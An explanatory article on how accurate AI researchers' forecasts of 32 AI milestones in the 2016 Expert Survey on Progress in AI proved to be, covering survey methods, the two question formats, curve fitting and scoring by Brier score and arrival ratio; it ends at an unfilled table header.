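# How accurate AI researchers' survey predictions of AI milestones have been

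## What were AI researchers asked to predict?

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers who publish on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do various kinds of work. These range from specific tasks, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, to all the work that humans do. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper on the first round was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

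Polls of AI experts before 2016 had produced median dates between 2035 and 2050 for something like human-level AI. A survey in 2016 introduced a list of 32 narrow tasks, which the survey team calls milestones. Most of them had never been forecast before, as far as Grace knew when writing up the results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Ten years later, many of the dates that researchers gave for these milestones have passed, so the forecasts can now be checked for accuracy.

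### Who answered

Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first round with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, academics at Oxford and Yale. They invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, to take part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presents the main results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a journal in October 2025, covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

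| Round | Open for answers | Invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

In 2022 AI Impacts contacted only half of the eligible authors because it was sharing its list of email addresses with another survey. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to about 20,000 people. Authors from the new venues gave much the same answers as those from the old ones, so the change of pool does not seem to explain differences between the rounds.

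The results of the fourth round, held in 2024, took longer to appear. In October 2025 Grace still described them as "coming soon", but they have since come out as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 people who answered the year before.

A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect a rate nearer 10%. The rate matters less than whether nonrespondents think differently from respondents. To limit that risk, AI Impacts kept its invitations vague (the 2023 letter gave the topic as "the future of AI progress") and paid respondents. In a 2023 pilot, a group offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than a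 group offered nothing, and the team then extended the offer to everyone.

The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to take part. The first round also leaned towards universities, with 82% of respondents working in academia and 21% in industry, including some who worked in both. Having fewer people from industry is a mild concern for a survey about what the richest laboratories could build, because many of the people who know those laboratories best work in them.

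The respondents were well informed about AI but were not practised forecasters. In 2023, only 7.6% of them said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. The milestones were one part of a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes, by the team's estimate, so few of the answers can have involved much calculation.

### The milestones

The 2022 and 2023 surveys included all 32 milestones from 2016. Each researcher saw only four milestones, drawn at random, which kept the survey short but reduced the number of answers per milestone. In 2016 some milestones received as few as 24 answers, compared with around 250 each in 2023. If the 24 covers both of the question formats described below, as seems likely, a 2016 median for one format may be based on about a dozen people's answers.

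One task is to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Another is to play new levels of the video game Angry Birds "better than the best human players". AI must also write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and not be flagged by plagiarism detectors. One of the harder tasks is to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The rest include translation, telephone banking, transcribing speech in a noisy room, composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, assembling any Lego set from its instructions, and having a two-legged robot outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres of city streets.

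The standard a system must meet varies by task. For laundry, the comparison is with an ordinary employee; for Angry Birds, with the best human player; and for one of the Atari tasks, with a novice. Some milestones involve no human comparison. For example, one requires a system to give "good answers" to factual questions that have no settled answer, such as what causes the demographic transition, but the survey does not define "good".

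Other milestones restrict how the machine may learn. The milestone for the board game Go requires a machine to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played themselves. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already shown that it could beat the best players, but without meeting this limit. According to a note beneath the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and the champion Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his lifetime. The Python milestone requires a system to write code for a simple sorting algorithm such as quicksort, given only a description of a sorted list and a few examples of lists being sorted by the algorithm. Short labels such as "beat humans at Go" can mislead readers because they leave out these conditions.

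Several questions included similar notes on the state of the art, and AI Impacts made small edits to them over the years. In 2016 the note on sorting long lists of numbers said that Neural Turing Machines, a type of neural network, "have not been able to do this". By 2023 it said that the original ones "could not". These edits didn't change the tasks, so answers from different rounds are comparable. AI Impacts also kept all the old milestones on the list, whether or not it thought machines had already reached them. Some respondents in 2022 and 2023 may therefore have given future dates for things that a laboratory could already do.

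In 2023 AI Impacts added seven milestones, and they have a different flavour:

- solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems;
- install the electrical wiring in a new house;
- download an open-source large language model and fine-tune it (train it further) so that it scores better on a chosen test;
- find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users;
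- replicate a published machine-learning study;
- carry out a new machine-learning study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference;
- build a website that can take payments, from the visible pages to the secure handling of the money.

All of these require the machine to work without further human input, and most start from a one-sentence instruction. The 2023 additions are closer to whole pieces of paid work than most of the 2016 tasks, which are single performances, like a song or a game.

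### "Feasible", and two ways of asking when

Researchers predicted when each task would become feasible for a machine. The survey defines a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories in the field could build, in under a year, a system that does it. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to build one.

A milestone can meet this definition even if nobody sells or builds the system. A robot that outruns the best human runners could be feasible for years while no company sees a reason to make one. Cost matters only if it exceeds the budget of a very rich laboratory. The definition suits a question about technical progress because it leaves out commercial decisions that AI researchers have no special knowledge of. But it also makes the answers harder to check later, since outsiders can see what laboratories have demonstrated but not what they could have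 built.

AI Impacts put the question of timing in two formats. It assigned each respondent to one of them at random and kept to that format for the whole survey. The fixed-probabilities question asks in how many years the chance that the task is feasible will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years question turns this round and asks how likely the task is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For human-level AI the last period was 40 years, because of a typing error in 2016 that later rounds kept for the sake of consistency.)

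Both formats measure the same belief, the probability F(t) that a respondent assigns to a task being feasible within t years. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group give the values of t at which F(t) equals 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and those in the fixed-years group give F(10), F(20) and F(50). Each respondent thus supplies three points on a rising curve, and someone with perfectly consistent beliefs would supply points on the same curve in either format.

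In practice, the two halves of the sample gave inconsistent answers. For laundry in 2016, the median answers were 2, 5.5 and 10 years in the fixed-probabilities group, and 55%, 95% and 99% in the fixed-years group. The first group therefore reached even odds at 5.5 years, while the second gave only a 55% chance after ten years. The fixed-years format generally gives later dates, so the choice of format affects any judgment of whether the researchers' predictions were too early or too late.

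Some respondents evidently found the questions confusing. In 2023 the team discarded 555 answers, from 206 respondents, in which a milestone was less likely to be reached by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

### Two versions of human-level AI

The survey also asked, in two ways, when machines will be able to do everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". In 2022 and 2023, they also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

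This definition is deliberately demanding. HLMI requires a machine to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while an earlier survey's definition required only that a machine could carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. The milestones have no price condition.

The second version concerns full automation of labour, which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do them better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents first estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become fully automatable. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last and estimated a date for it, before estimating a date for full automation of labour. The four jobs are not among the 32 milestones, although the abstract of the 2017 paper lists truck driving and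 surgery in the same sentence as essay-writing, which is one.

In each of the first three rounds, respondents predicted that full automation of labour would come more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2023 they put full automation at 2116 and HLMI at 2047. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave such different dates.

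### Why the milestones matter

The milestones are a better test of the researchers' forecasting than those two dates. Neither date can be checked for a long time, and each concerns a single event, which is little evidence of whether people who gave it a 50% chance were good forecasters. In 2016, the researchers as a group gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026.

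It was unclear from the beginning how accurate the predictions would prove. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues cited a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. AI might be even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. But they also noted that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, which experts could use to make predictions, and that the average of many guesses is usually much more accurate than a guess picked at random. Eight years later, in the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace advised treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

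The 2017 paper also said that, because researchers expected so many milestones within the coming decade, the outcomes would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". That was probably too hopeful, because each person dated only four milestones, which is too few to tell skill from luck. The outcomes are a much better test of the researchers as a group.

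## How can a survey forecast be compared with what happened?

To test the researchers as a group, a grader has to combine dozens of people's answers about a milestone into a single forecast, decide whether and when machines reached the milestone, and measure the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Each step involves choices, and some of these choices can change whether the milestone counts as arriving earlier or later than forecast.

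### Turning many answers into one forecast

Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, using the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. Two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, fix the whole curve. The probability that the task is feasible within t years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For each person the team picks the k and θ that minimise the sum of (p − F(t))² over the three points, where p is the probability the person gave for t years. This is the method of least squares. The team then averages the probabilities that all the individual curves give for each future year. The year in which this average reaches 50% is the published date.

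The curves are needed because the two question formats yield answers at different points. One person's "50% in ten years" can't be directly averaged with another's "30% within ten years, 60% within twenty", but two full curves can be averaged at any year.

Averaging probabilities also avoids the problem that answers of "never" cause when averaging dates. In 2023 Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years, and a few of them are enough to make an average of dates useless. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the mean answer for when full automation of labour would have an even chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. In an average of probabilities, someone who answers "never" counts as roughly zero for each year, which limits their effect on the result.

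Adamczewski re-analysed the 2023 answers and found several faults in the method. One is that a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI can compose a Top 40 song within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20, which were the median answers in 2016. A gamma curve that passes through the last two points gives about 15% at five years instead of 10%.

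Fitting by least squares makes some of these misfits much worse. A miss of five percentage points counts the same at 50% as at 99%, although it is a far bigger change of belief near 99%. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor and recommends measuring misfit with log loss instead, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

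These faults have little effect on the dates. The worst fits miss the 10% or the 90% point, but never the 50% point. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. Adamczewski says the reason is not entirely clear, but most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice of average has a larger effect. An arithmetic mean barely changes when a very small probability becomes even smaller. If one person gives 1% and another gives 10%, the mean is 5.5%; if the first person gives 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Adamczewski instead takes the median of the probabilities, which gives a steeper curve, with lower chances in the early years and higher ones later. But Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement, and chose the median mainly because it is the same whether taken over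 years or over probabilities.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a third method for a similar survey that they ran in 2019. They drew one curve from the median shape number and the median scale number across respondents. They cite evidence that this method produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. On their data, it gave a steeper curve than the mean did, but nearly the same 50% year. They also point out that any gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%. It therefore can't represent the view that a task may never be feasible, so the far end of such a forecast deserves little trust.

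### How much the question format matters

The question format affects the milestone dates far more than the curve fitting does. AI Impacts published the unprocessed medians for both halves of the 2016 sample. In the fixed-probabilities group, 28 of the 32 milestones had a median date within ten years. In the fixed-years group, only 16 had a median chance of at least 50% within ten years. The 2017 paper's figure of 20 comes from the published forecast, which combines the two groups.

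| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance (fixed-probabilities) | Chance within ten years (fixed-years) | Years to a 50% chance (combined forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | 3 |
| High-school history essay | 7 | 25% | 9.6 |
| Go, with no more practice than a human | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 |
| Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% | 11.4 |
| Song that passes for a particular artist's | 10 | 60% | 10.8 |
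| Putnam competition | 35 | 5% | 33.8 |

Whether a milestone counts as early or late can depend on which forecast it is compared with, because researchers can answer differently when asked for a date than when asked for a probability. For the Top 40 song, those asked for a date gave even odds of it happening within ten years, while those asked for a probability gave it a 27.5% chance over the same period. The forecasts for Go differ even more. If a program first met the Go milestone at the start of 2030, it would be about five years late by the fixed-probabilities median but four years early by the combined forecast.

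Comparing years with percentages does not explain the gap. An even-odds date at most ten years away amounts to at least a 50% chance within ten years, so two groups with the same beliefs would fall on the same side of that 50% threshold. The split was random, so there is no reason to think that one group was more optimistic to begin with. With so few answers per milestone, chance could explain some of the individual gaps, but probably not the overall pattern.

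The effect is larger for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance within 34. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities format shortened forecasts of human-level AI by 57%. AI Impacts found much the same effect when it put the questions to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

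Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, disputes the claim that fixed-years answers are consistently later than fixed-probabilities answers, and the medians support Levermore's objection. Fifteen milestones had a fixed-probabilities median of exactly ten years. The fixed-years group gave less than a 50% chance within ten years for seven of them, exactly 50% for five, and more than 50% for three (transcribing speech, assembling Lego and imitating a particular artist).

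It is uncertain why the two formats give different answers, but a plausible explanation is that people take cues from the numbers in the question. The fixed-years question lists 10, 20 and 50 years, so respondents may treat fifty years as a normal horizon and ten years as soon, and give the ten-year date a fairly low probability. The fixed-probabilities question mentions no dates, so respondents may choose small round numbers, which would account for the fifteen medians of exactly ten years. A respondent who types "10" may only mean "in a decade or so". The count of 28 is therefore sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the group had been slightly more cautious, only about a dozen milestones would have fallen within ten years.

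Neither format is known to be more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. From here on, "median date" means the fixed-probabilities median unless the text names another, because these medians are easier to check against events. They are dates that respondents gave, without curve fitting. They are usually earlier than the other format's dates, so a milestone tends to look later when measured against them than against the combined forecast.

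### Deciding whether a milestone has arrived

Outsiders cannot see whether a task is feasible in the survey's sense, so graders have to make do with public demonstrations.

A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task may also be feasible without one, because a laboratory may not have disclosed its system or may never have tried to build one. Levermore counted only publicly disclosed results and calls the resulting count of milestones reached "probably conservative". Dates taken from demonstrations will therefore tend to be late. This bias is probably small for a skill like coding, where companies compete to show off each advance, but it could be large for learning Go from only 50,000 games, since no product depends on it.

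Levermore partly corrected for this by checking the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, although about six and a half had passed. If a laboratory took less than a year to build a system it showed in February 2023, the task was already feasible in early 2022. This adjustment accounts for the building time allowed in the definition, but not for secrecy or lack of interest.

A grader can also date a milestone too early by accepting one impressive video as proof. A company can publish its best result and leave out the failures, but many of the milestones require reliability. The Lego milestone covers "any" set, and the mathematical research milestone requires a system to prove publishable theorems "routinely".

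Even with good evidence, the wording can leave room for two verdicts. "The best human Starcraft 2 players" could mean leading professionals in general or the reigning champion. The Python milestone's limit to a description and a few examples could restrict what the system sees when it receives the task, or everything it ever saw in training, and a language model that has read thousands of sorting programs passes on the first reading and fails on the second. Three verdicts allow for this:

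- Met: public evidence satisfies the wording.
- Disputed: public evidence satisfies the wording on one reasonable reading but not on another.
- Not met: no public evidence satisfies the wording.

A milestone's arrival date is the date of the first public result that satisfies its wording. "Not met" means that no such result has been found, though the task may still be feasible in the survey's sense. Disputed milestones are best counted both as met and as not met, which gives a range for the total. Some milestones call for a certain quality, such as a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40". The song does not strictly have to chart, but an actual chart position is much better evidence than a critic's opinion that it could have charted.

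### Measuring the error

The arrival ratio compares how long a milestone took with how long the researchers expected it to take:

arrival ratio = (years from survey to arrival) / (years from survey to median date)

A Top 40 song that arrived eight years after the 2016 survey would be early, with a ratio of 8/10, or 0.8. One that arrived after fifteen years would have a ratio of 1.5. A ratio is fairer than a difference in years because missing by three years is a minor error in a 35-year forecast but a serious one in a three-year forecast. If the researchers' medians were good, about half of all milestones would have a ratio below 1.

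The ratio is more sensitive to delays when the forecast is short. If a laboratory waits a year to publish its result, that adds 0.33 to the ratio for winning the World Series of Poker, which had a median forecast of three years, but only 0.03 for the Putnam competition, which had a median of 35 years. Public demonstrations tend to come late, so using their dates distorts the ratio most for the milestones that researchers expected soonest.

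The arrival ratio uses only the median date. The Brier score tests the probabilities themselves. A grader picks a cut-off date, notes the probability p that the forecast gave each milestone of arriving by then, and sets the outcome o to 1 if it arrived and 0 if it did not. For N milestones,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Take three imaginary milestones:

| Milestone | Probability | Arrived by the cut-off? | Squared gap |
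|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 50% | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| C | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The sum is 1.07, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.36. Most of that comes from C, where the forecast was confident and wrong. If C had not arrived, it would have added only 0.01 to the sum, and the score would have been 0.09.

A perfect score is 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average, as Levermore notes. A tougher benchmark is the score of someone who knows how many milestones will arrive but not which ones. If 30% arrive, this person gives each milestone a 30% chance and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Nobody knows that number in advance, but a forecaster who does no better has shown little skill at telling the easy tasks from the hard ones.

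Scoring the survey this way requires a probability for the cut-off date, which usually falls between the dates that respondents gave. Levermore rounded down, using the probability for the nearest earlier date. For telephone banking, the median answers gave a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 6. At 5.5 years, Levermore's rule therefore gives 10%, whereas a straight line between the two points gives 43%. If the milestone has arrived, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.81 under the rule and 0.32 on the straight line. Levermore says that rounding down unfairly penalises the researchers, but it does so only for milestones that have arrived. For the others, the lower probability gives a better score, here 0.01 instead of 0.19.

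Near misses also score badly under a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that happens on 14 July, a week after the date in the question. A forecaster who was confident it would happen by 7 July gets a bad score, though most people would call the forecast nearly right. The arrival ratio handles this better because a week's delay hardly changes it.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a group gives twenty milestones a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, about ten should have arrived by then. Testing this requires many milestones, but at Levermore's cut-off only seven had a rounded probability of 50%, and one had 90%. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave seven independent events a 50% chance each, between two and five would happen seven times out of eight, so any result in that range is unremarkable. The milestones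 are also not independent, because a single advance in language models can bring several of them at once. They therefore provide less information about calibration than seven independent events would.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to say which milestones will come first. Someone who gives every milestone a 30% chance, for example, is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them arrive. The Brier score improves with both calibration and the ability to separate likely tasks from unlikely ones, so it is useful alongside the arrival ratio.

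### Milestones that have not arrived yet

Averaging the arrival ratios of only the milestones that have arrived gives a wrong measure of the forecasts' accuracy, because it leaves out the slow ones. Statisticians call this problem censoring, and medical researchers face it whenever a trial ends while some of the patients are still alive.

Suppose a milestone has a median forecast of ten years and a grader checks 5.5 years after the survey. The milestone can be on the list of arrivals only if it came early, with a ratio of actual to forecast time of at most 5.5/10, or 0.55. A milestone that will take 9, 12 or 20 years would not be on the list yet. The highest ratio an arrival can have is the time since the survey divided by the median. For the 2016 survey, that time was about 10.5 years by December 2026.

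| Median (years) | Example | Highest possible ratio after 5.5 years | Highest possible ratio after 10.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | World Series of Poker | 1.83 | 3.50 |
| 5 | Factual questions, answered from the web | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| 10 | Top 40 song | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 35 | Putnam competition | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Six of the ten milestones that Levermore judged met in 2023 had median forecasts of ten years. Those dates had not yet arrived, so all six were bound to look early, however skilled the researchers were at forecasting. Looking only at milestones that are still unmet after their median date is the opposite mistake, since all of those are late.

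The remedy is to count every milestone, including those that have not arrived. If the median forecast was four years and a milestone has not arrived after 10.5, its ratio of actual to predicted time must be at least 2.6. A grader can also select milestones by forecast instead of outcome, taking all those with a median date before the cut-off and checking whether about half have arrived. The Brier score also includes milestones that failed to arrive.

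Ten years is long enough for these checks to work on most of the 2016 list, but four milestones have medians of twenty years or more: translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, the Putnam competition and research-level mathematics. None of these can be late yet, and any that has already arrived came before its median date. An early arrival can still count against the forecast if it came before the date by which researchers gave the milestone a 10% chance. They gave the Putnam milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, so they thought arrival within ten years was less than 10% likely.

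## How accurate did the 2016 survey look in 2023?

Two people graded the 2016 forecasts in the first half of 2023. Levermore thought the researchers had done "a fairly good job", and the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought they had got progress "just right". The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that the researchers were about right on how many milestones would be reached by then but not very good at predicting which ones.

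### Levermore's score

Levermore judged 10 of the 32 milestones met by February 2023 and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. The 10 were winning at poker, sorting long lists, writing simple Python code, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, producing a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, explaining a machine's moves in a game, and answering three kinds of factual question.

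The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore's rounding rule sorts the milestones into just three groups, so the score is easy to rebuild. (Four milestones had not yet reached their 10% date, and Levermore counted those as 10% too.)

| Probability counted | Milestones | Met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
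| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125. More than 70% of the 6.80 comes from the six milestones that were reached even though the forecast gave them only a 10% chance.

Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed StarCraft from met to not met and explaining a machine's moves from not met to met, so the number of milestones met stayed at ten. The forecast for StarCraft was 50%, where either outcome adds 0.25, so the whole change in the score came from the other milestone, whose contribution rose from 0.01 to 0.81. The copy on AI Impacts' blog, Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), still gives 0.19.

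One changed verdict on a 10% milestone therefore moves the score by 0.025, which is a lot given how uncertain the verdicts are. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. If only the verdicts on 10% milestones changed, the score could range from 0.14 to 0.34. Both graders counted outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as not met in 2023, but an earlier post, *Atari early*, had concluded that a machine could probably already do this.

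### Did rounding down hurt the researchers?

Rounding down made almost no difference to the researchers' score. Using straight lines between the dated probabilities instead of rounding, as in the telephone banking example, gives a very slightly worse score of 0.216, compared with 0.2125. Levermore thought that rounding down and another shortcut together made the score roughly 5–10% worse.

Rounding also hid some of the researchers' mistakes. They gave the history essay about a 38% chance of arriving within 5.5 years, which the rounding rule counted as 10%. It counted their 80% for Angry Birds as 50%. Levermore judged that neither milestone had been met, so the lower numbers made the forecast look more accurate. Rounding did little harm to the forecast's score on most of the milestones that did arrive. Six of the ten were counted as 10%, and the straight lines put them at only 14% to 24%.

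The straight lines do change the expected number of milestones reached. The rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 and the unrounded ones to 9.2, which is close to the 9 that Levermore estimated by eye.

### Comparison with the base rate

The scores that Levermore used for comparison, 0.25 for answering 50% throughout and 0.33 for random guessing, are easy to beat when most milestones have not arrived. The tougher benchmark, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies to forecasts by language models, is to give every question the base rate, the share of events that happened. Here the base rate is 10 in 32, or 31.25%, and giving that probability to every milestone scores

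0.3125 × (1 − 0.3125) = 0.215

The researchers' 0.2125 is about 1% better. As far as the probabilities themselves go, then, they showed almost no skill.

Knowing the total in advance hardly matters to this comparison. Someone who expected nine arrivals, as the researchers did, and gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.216. Giving every milestone the same chance, anywhere between 20% and 40%, would have scored below 0.23.

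*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), on luck and skill in forecasting tournaments, splits the Brier score into three parts. With the sign arranged so that lower is better, the survey's score divides like this:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

0.2125 = 0.2148 − 0.0206 + 0.0183

Uncertainty is the base-rate score. Resolution is the gain from giving different probabilities to groups of events that turn out to happen at different rates. Reliability, despite its name, is the loss from poor calibration. The researchers gained a little from resolution but lost nearly all of it to poor calibration, mainly because a quarter of the milestones counted as having a 10% chance were reached.

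The poker milestone accounts for 72% of the gain. On the other 31 milestones, the researchers scored 0.219, compared with 0.206 for the base rate.

Even good forecasters can score near the base rate, since some questions are close to coin flips for everyone. The forecasting platform Metaculus made this argument after critics said its community's score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI was near chance. Metaculus said that even if the community's probabilities had been exactly right, it would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

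This defence is weaker for the survey. If the researchers' unrounded probabilities had been right, their expected score would have been about 0.15, well below their actual score. Bad luck could still explain the difference, especially since several milestones depended on the same advances in language models. The similarity between 0.207 and 0.21 also does not show that the researchers were as accurate as Metaculus. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that Brier scores are not comparable between sets of questions with different base rates.

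### Stretching and shuffling the forecasts

Levermore also tested whether the researchers would have scored better by being more cautious or more optimistic. Multiplying or dividing all their dates by 1.2 or 1.5 made the score worse in every case.

| Forecast dates | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.22 |
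| Unchanged | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Levermore concluded that people should trust the researchers' remaining forecasts slightly more and be slightly warier of estimates more than 1.5 times longer or shorter. But rounding produces much of the pattern. For thirteen milestones, the forecast probability reached 10% at exactly five years. Making the forecasts 1.2 times longer moves that point to six years, past the 5.5-year cut-off. Levermore's scores for the longer forecasts fit a rule under which these milestones dropped from 10% to 0%, so each one that had arrived added a full 1 to the sum. With straight-line interpolation instead, a 20% change in either direction makes hardly any difference. The test gives some reason to think the researchers were not wildly too early or too late overall, but little reason to think their dates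 were better than somewhat earlier or later ones.

In another test, Levermore shuffled the researchers' forecasts at random among the milestones, so that laundry might get the dates for poker. The score worsened to 0.31, but Levermore reported only one shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is a better 0.27, and about one in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. The researchers probably knew something about which tasks would come first, but this test is weak evidence for it.

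Grouping the milestones by median date shows where the predicted order was wrong. The expected numbers below are linearly interpolated from the median answers that AI Impacts published, and the verdicts are Levermore's.

| Median forecast | Milestones | Expected within 5.5 years | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5.5 years | 8 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 6 to 8.5 years | 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 years | 15 | 2.3 | 6 |
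| 20 years or more | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The close match between the 9 milestones expected and the 10 met came from two errors that cancelled out. Of the 13 milestones with medians under ten years, the researchers expected six or seven to be met, but only four were. Of the 15 they put ten years away, they expected about two and got six. Levermore's explanation was that AI had progressed faster in writing text and code than the researchers predicted, and more slowly in games and robotics.

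### Alexander's grading

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the year each milestone arrived with its median forecast date instead of using the Brier score. He counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, saw no bias in either direction, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

The survey looks less accurate when judged by the dates in Alexander's own table. Six milestones came early and two, poker and the history essay, came in the forecast year. Eight came late or were overdue. Translation could count as a ninth, but its median date was 2023 and the year was only half over. All six early milestones had median dates in 2026, so any arrival by 2023 had to count as early. Nearly all the milestones whose median dates had arrived were late, though three of them were late by a year or less.

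Alexander also checked the dates by which the researchers were 90% sure that milestones would be reached, and found that they had been wrong only about Angry Birds, which they had expected a machine to master by 2022. But only three of the 32 milestones had a 90% date before June 2023. The other two were poker and the grouping of unfamiliar images. One failure in three is more than a well-calibrated group should usually have, though three cases are far too few to judge by.

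Alexander qualified the praise in the same article, noting that the two question formats produced conflicting answers and that researchers in the 2022 survey gave future dates for things machines could already do. He suspected that many respondents give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a hard problem, no matter when they are asked. If so, the 2016 group may have been accurate partly because it was asked at the right time.

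The two graders agreed on 31 of the 32 verdicts, but not independently. They compared notes after Levermore published, and Alexander's objections prompted the two corrections that raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

Alexander counted the high-school history essay milestone as met in 2023 because he regarded essays as an obvious strength of ChatGPT. Levermore counted it as not met after searching for a documented case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks and finding none. One teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot soon persuaded Levermore that AI could do the task, but only after the February cut-off. If Levermore had counted the milestone as met, the researchers' score would have risen to 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for giving every milestone the new base rate of 11 in 32.

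In 2016, the researchers who answered in the fixed-probabilities format gave a median date of 2023 for the essay. Alexander considered this the researchers' most striking success, because AI reached the milestone that year. But the same group's 10% and 90% dates were 2018 and 2031, so its forecast hardly singled out 2023. The researchers who answered in the other format gave the essay only a 25% chance by 2026.

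## When did the language, knowledge and coding milestones arrive?

Eleven of the 32 milestones from 2016 concern language, factual knowledge or code. By 5 December 2026, AI had met five, three were disputed and three had not been met. For each disputed milestone, the table gives the date and ratio under the interpretation that counts it as met.

| Task | 2016 median date | Date met | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
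|---|---|---|---|---|
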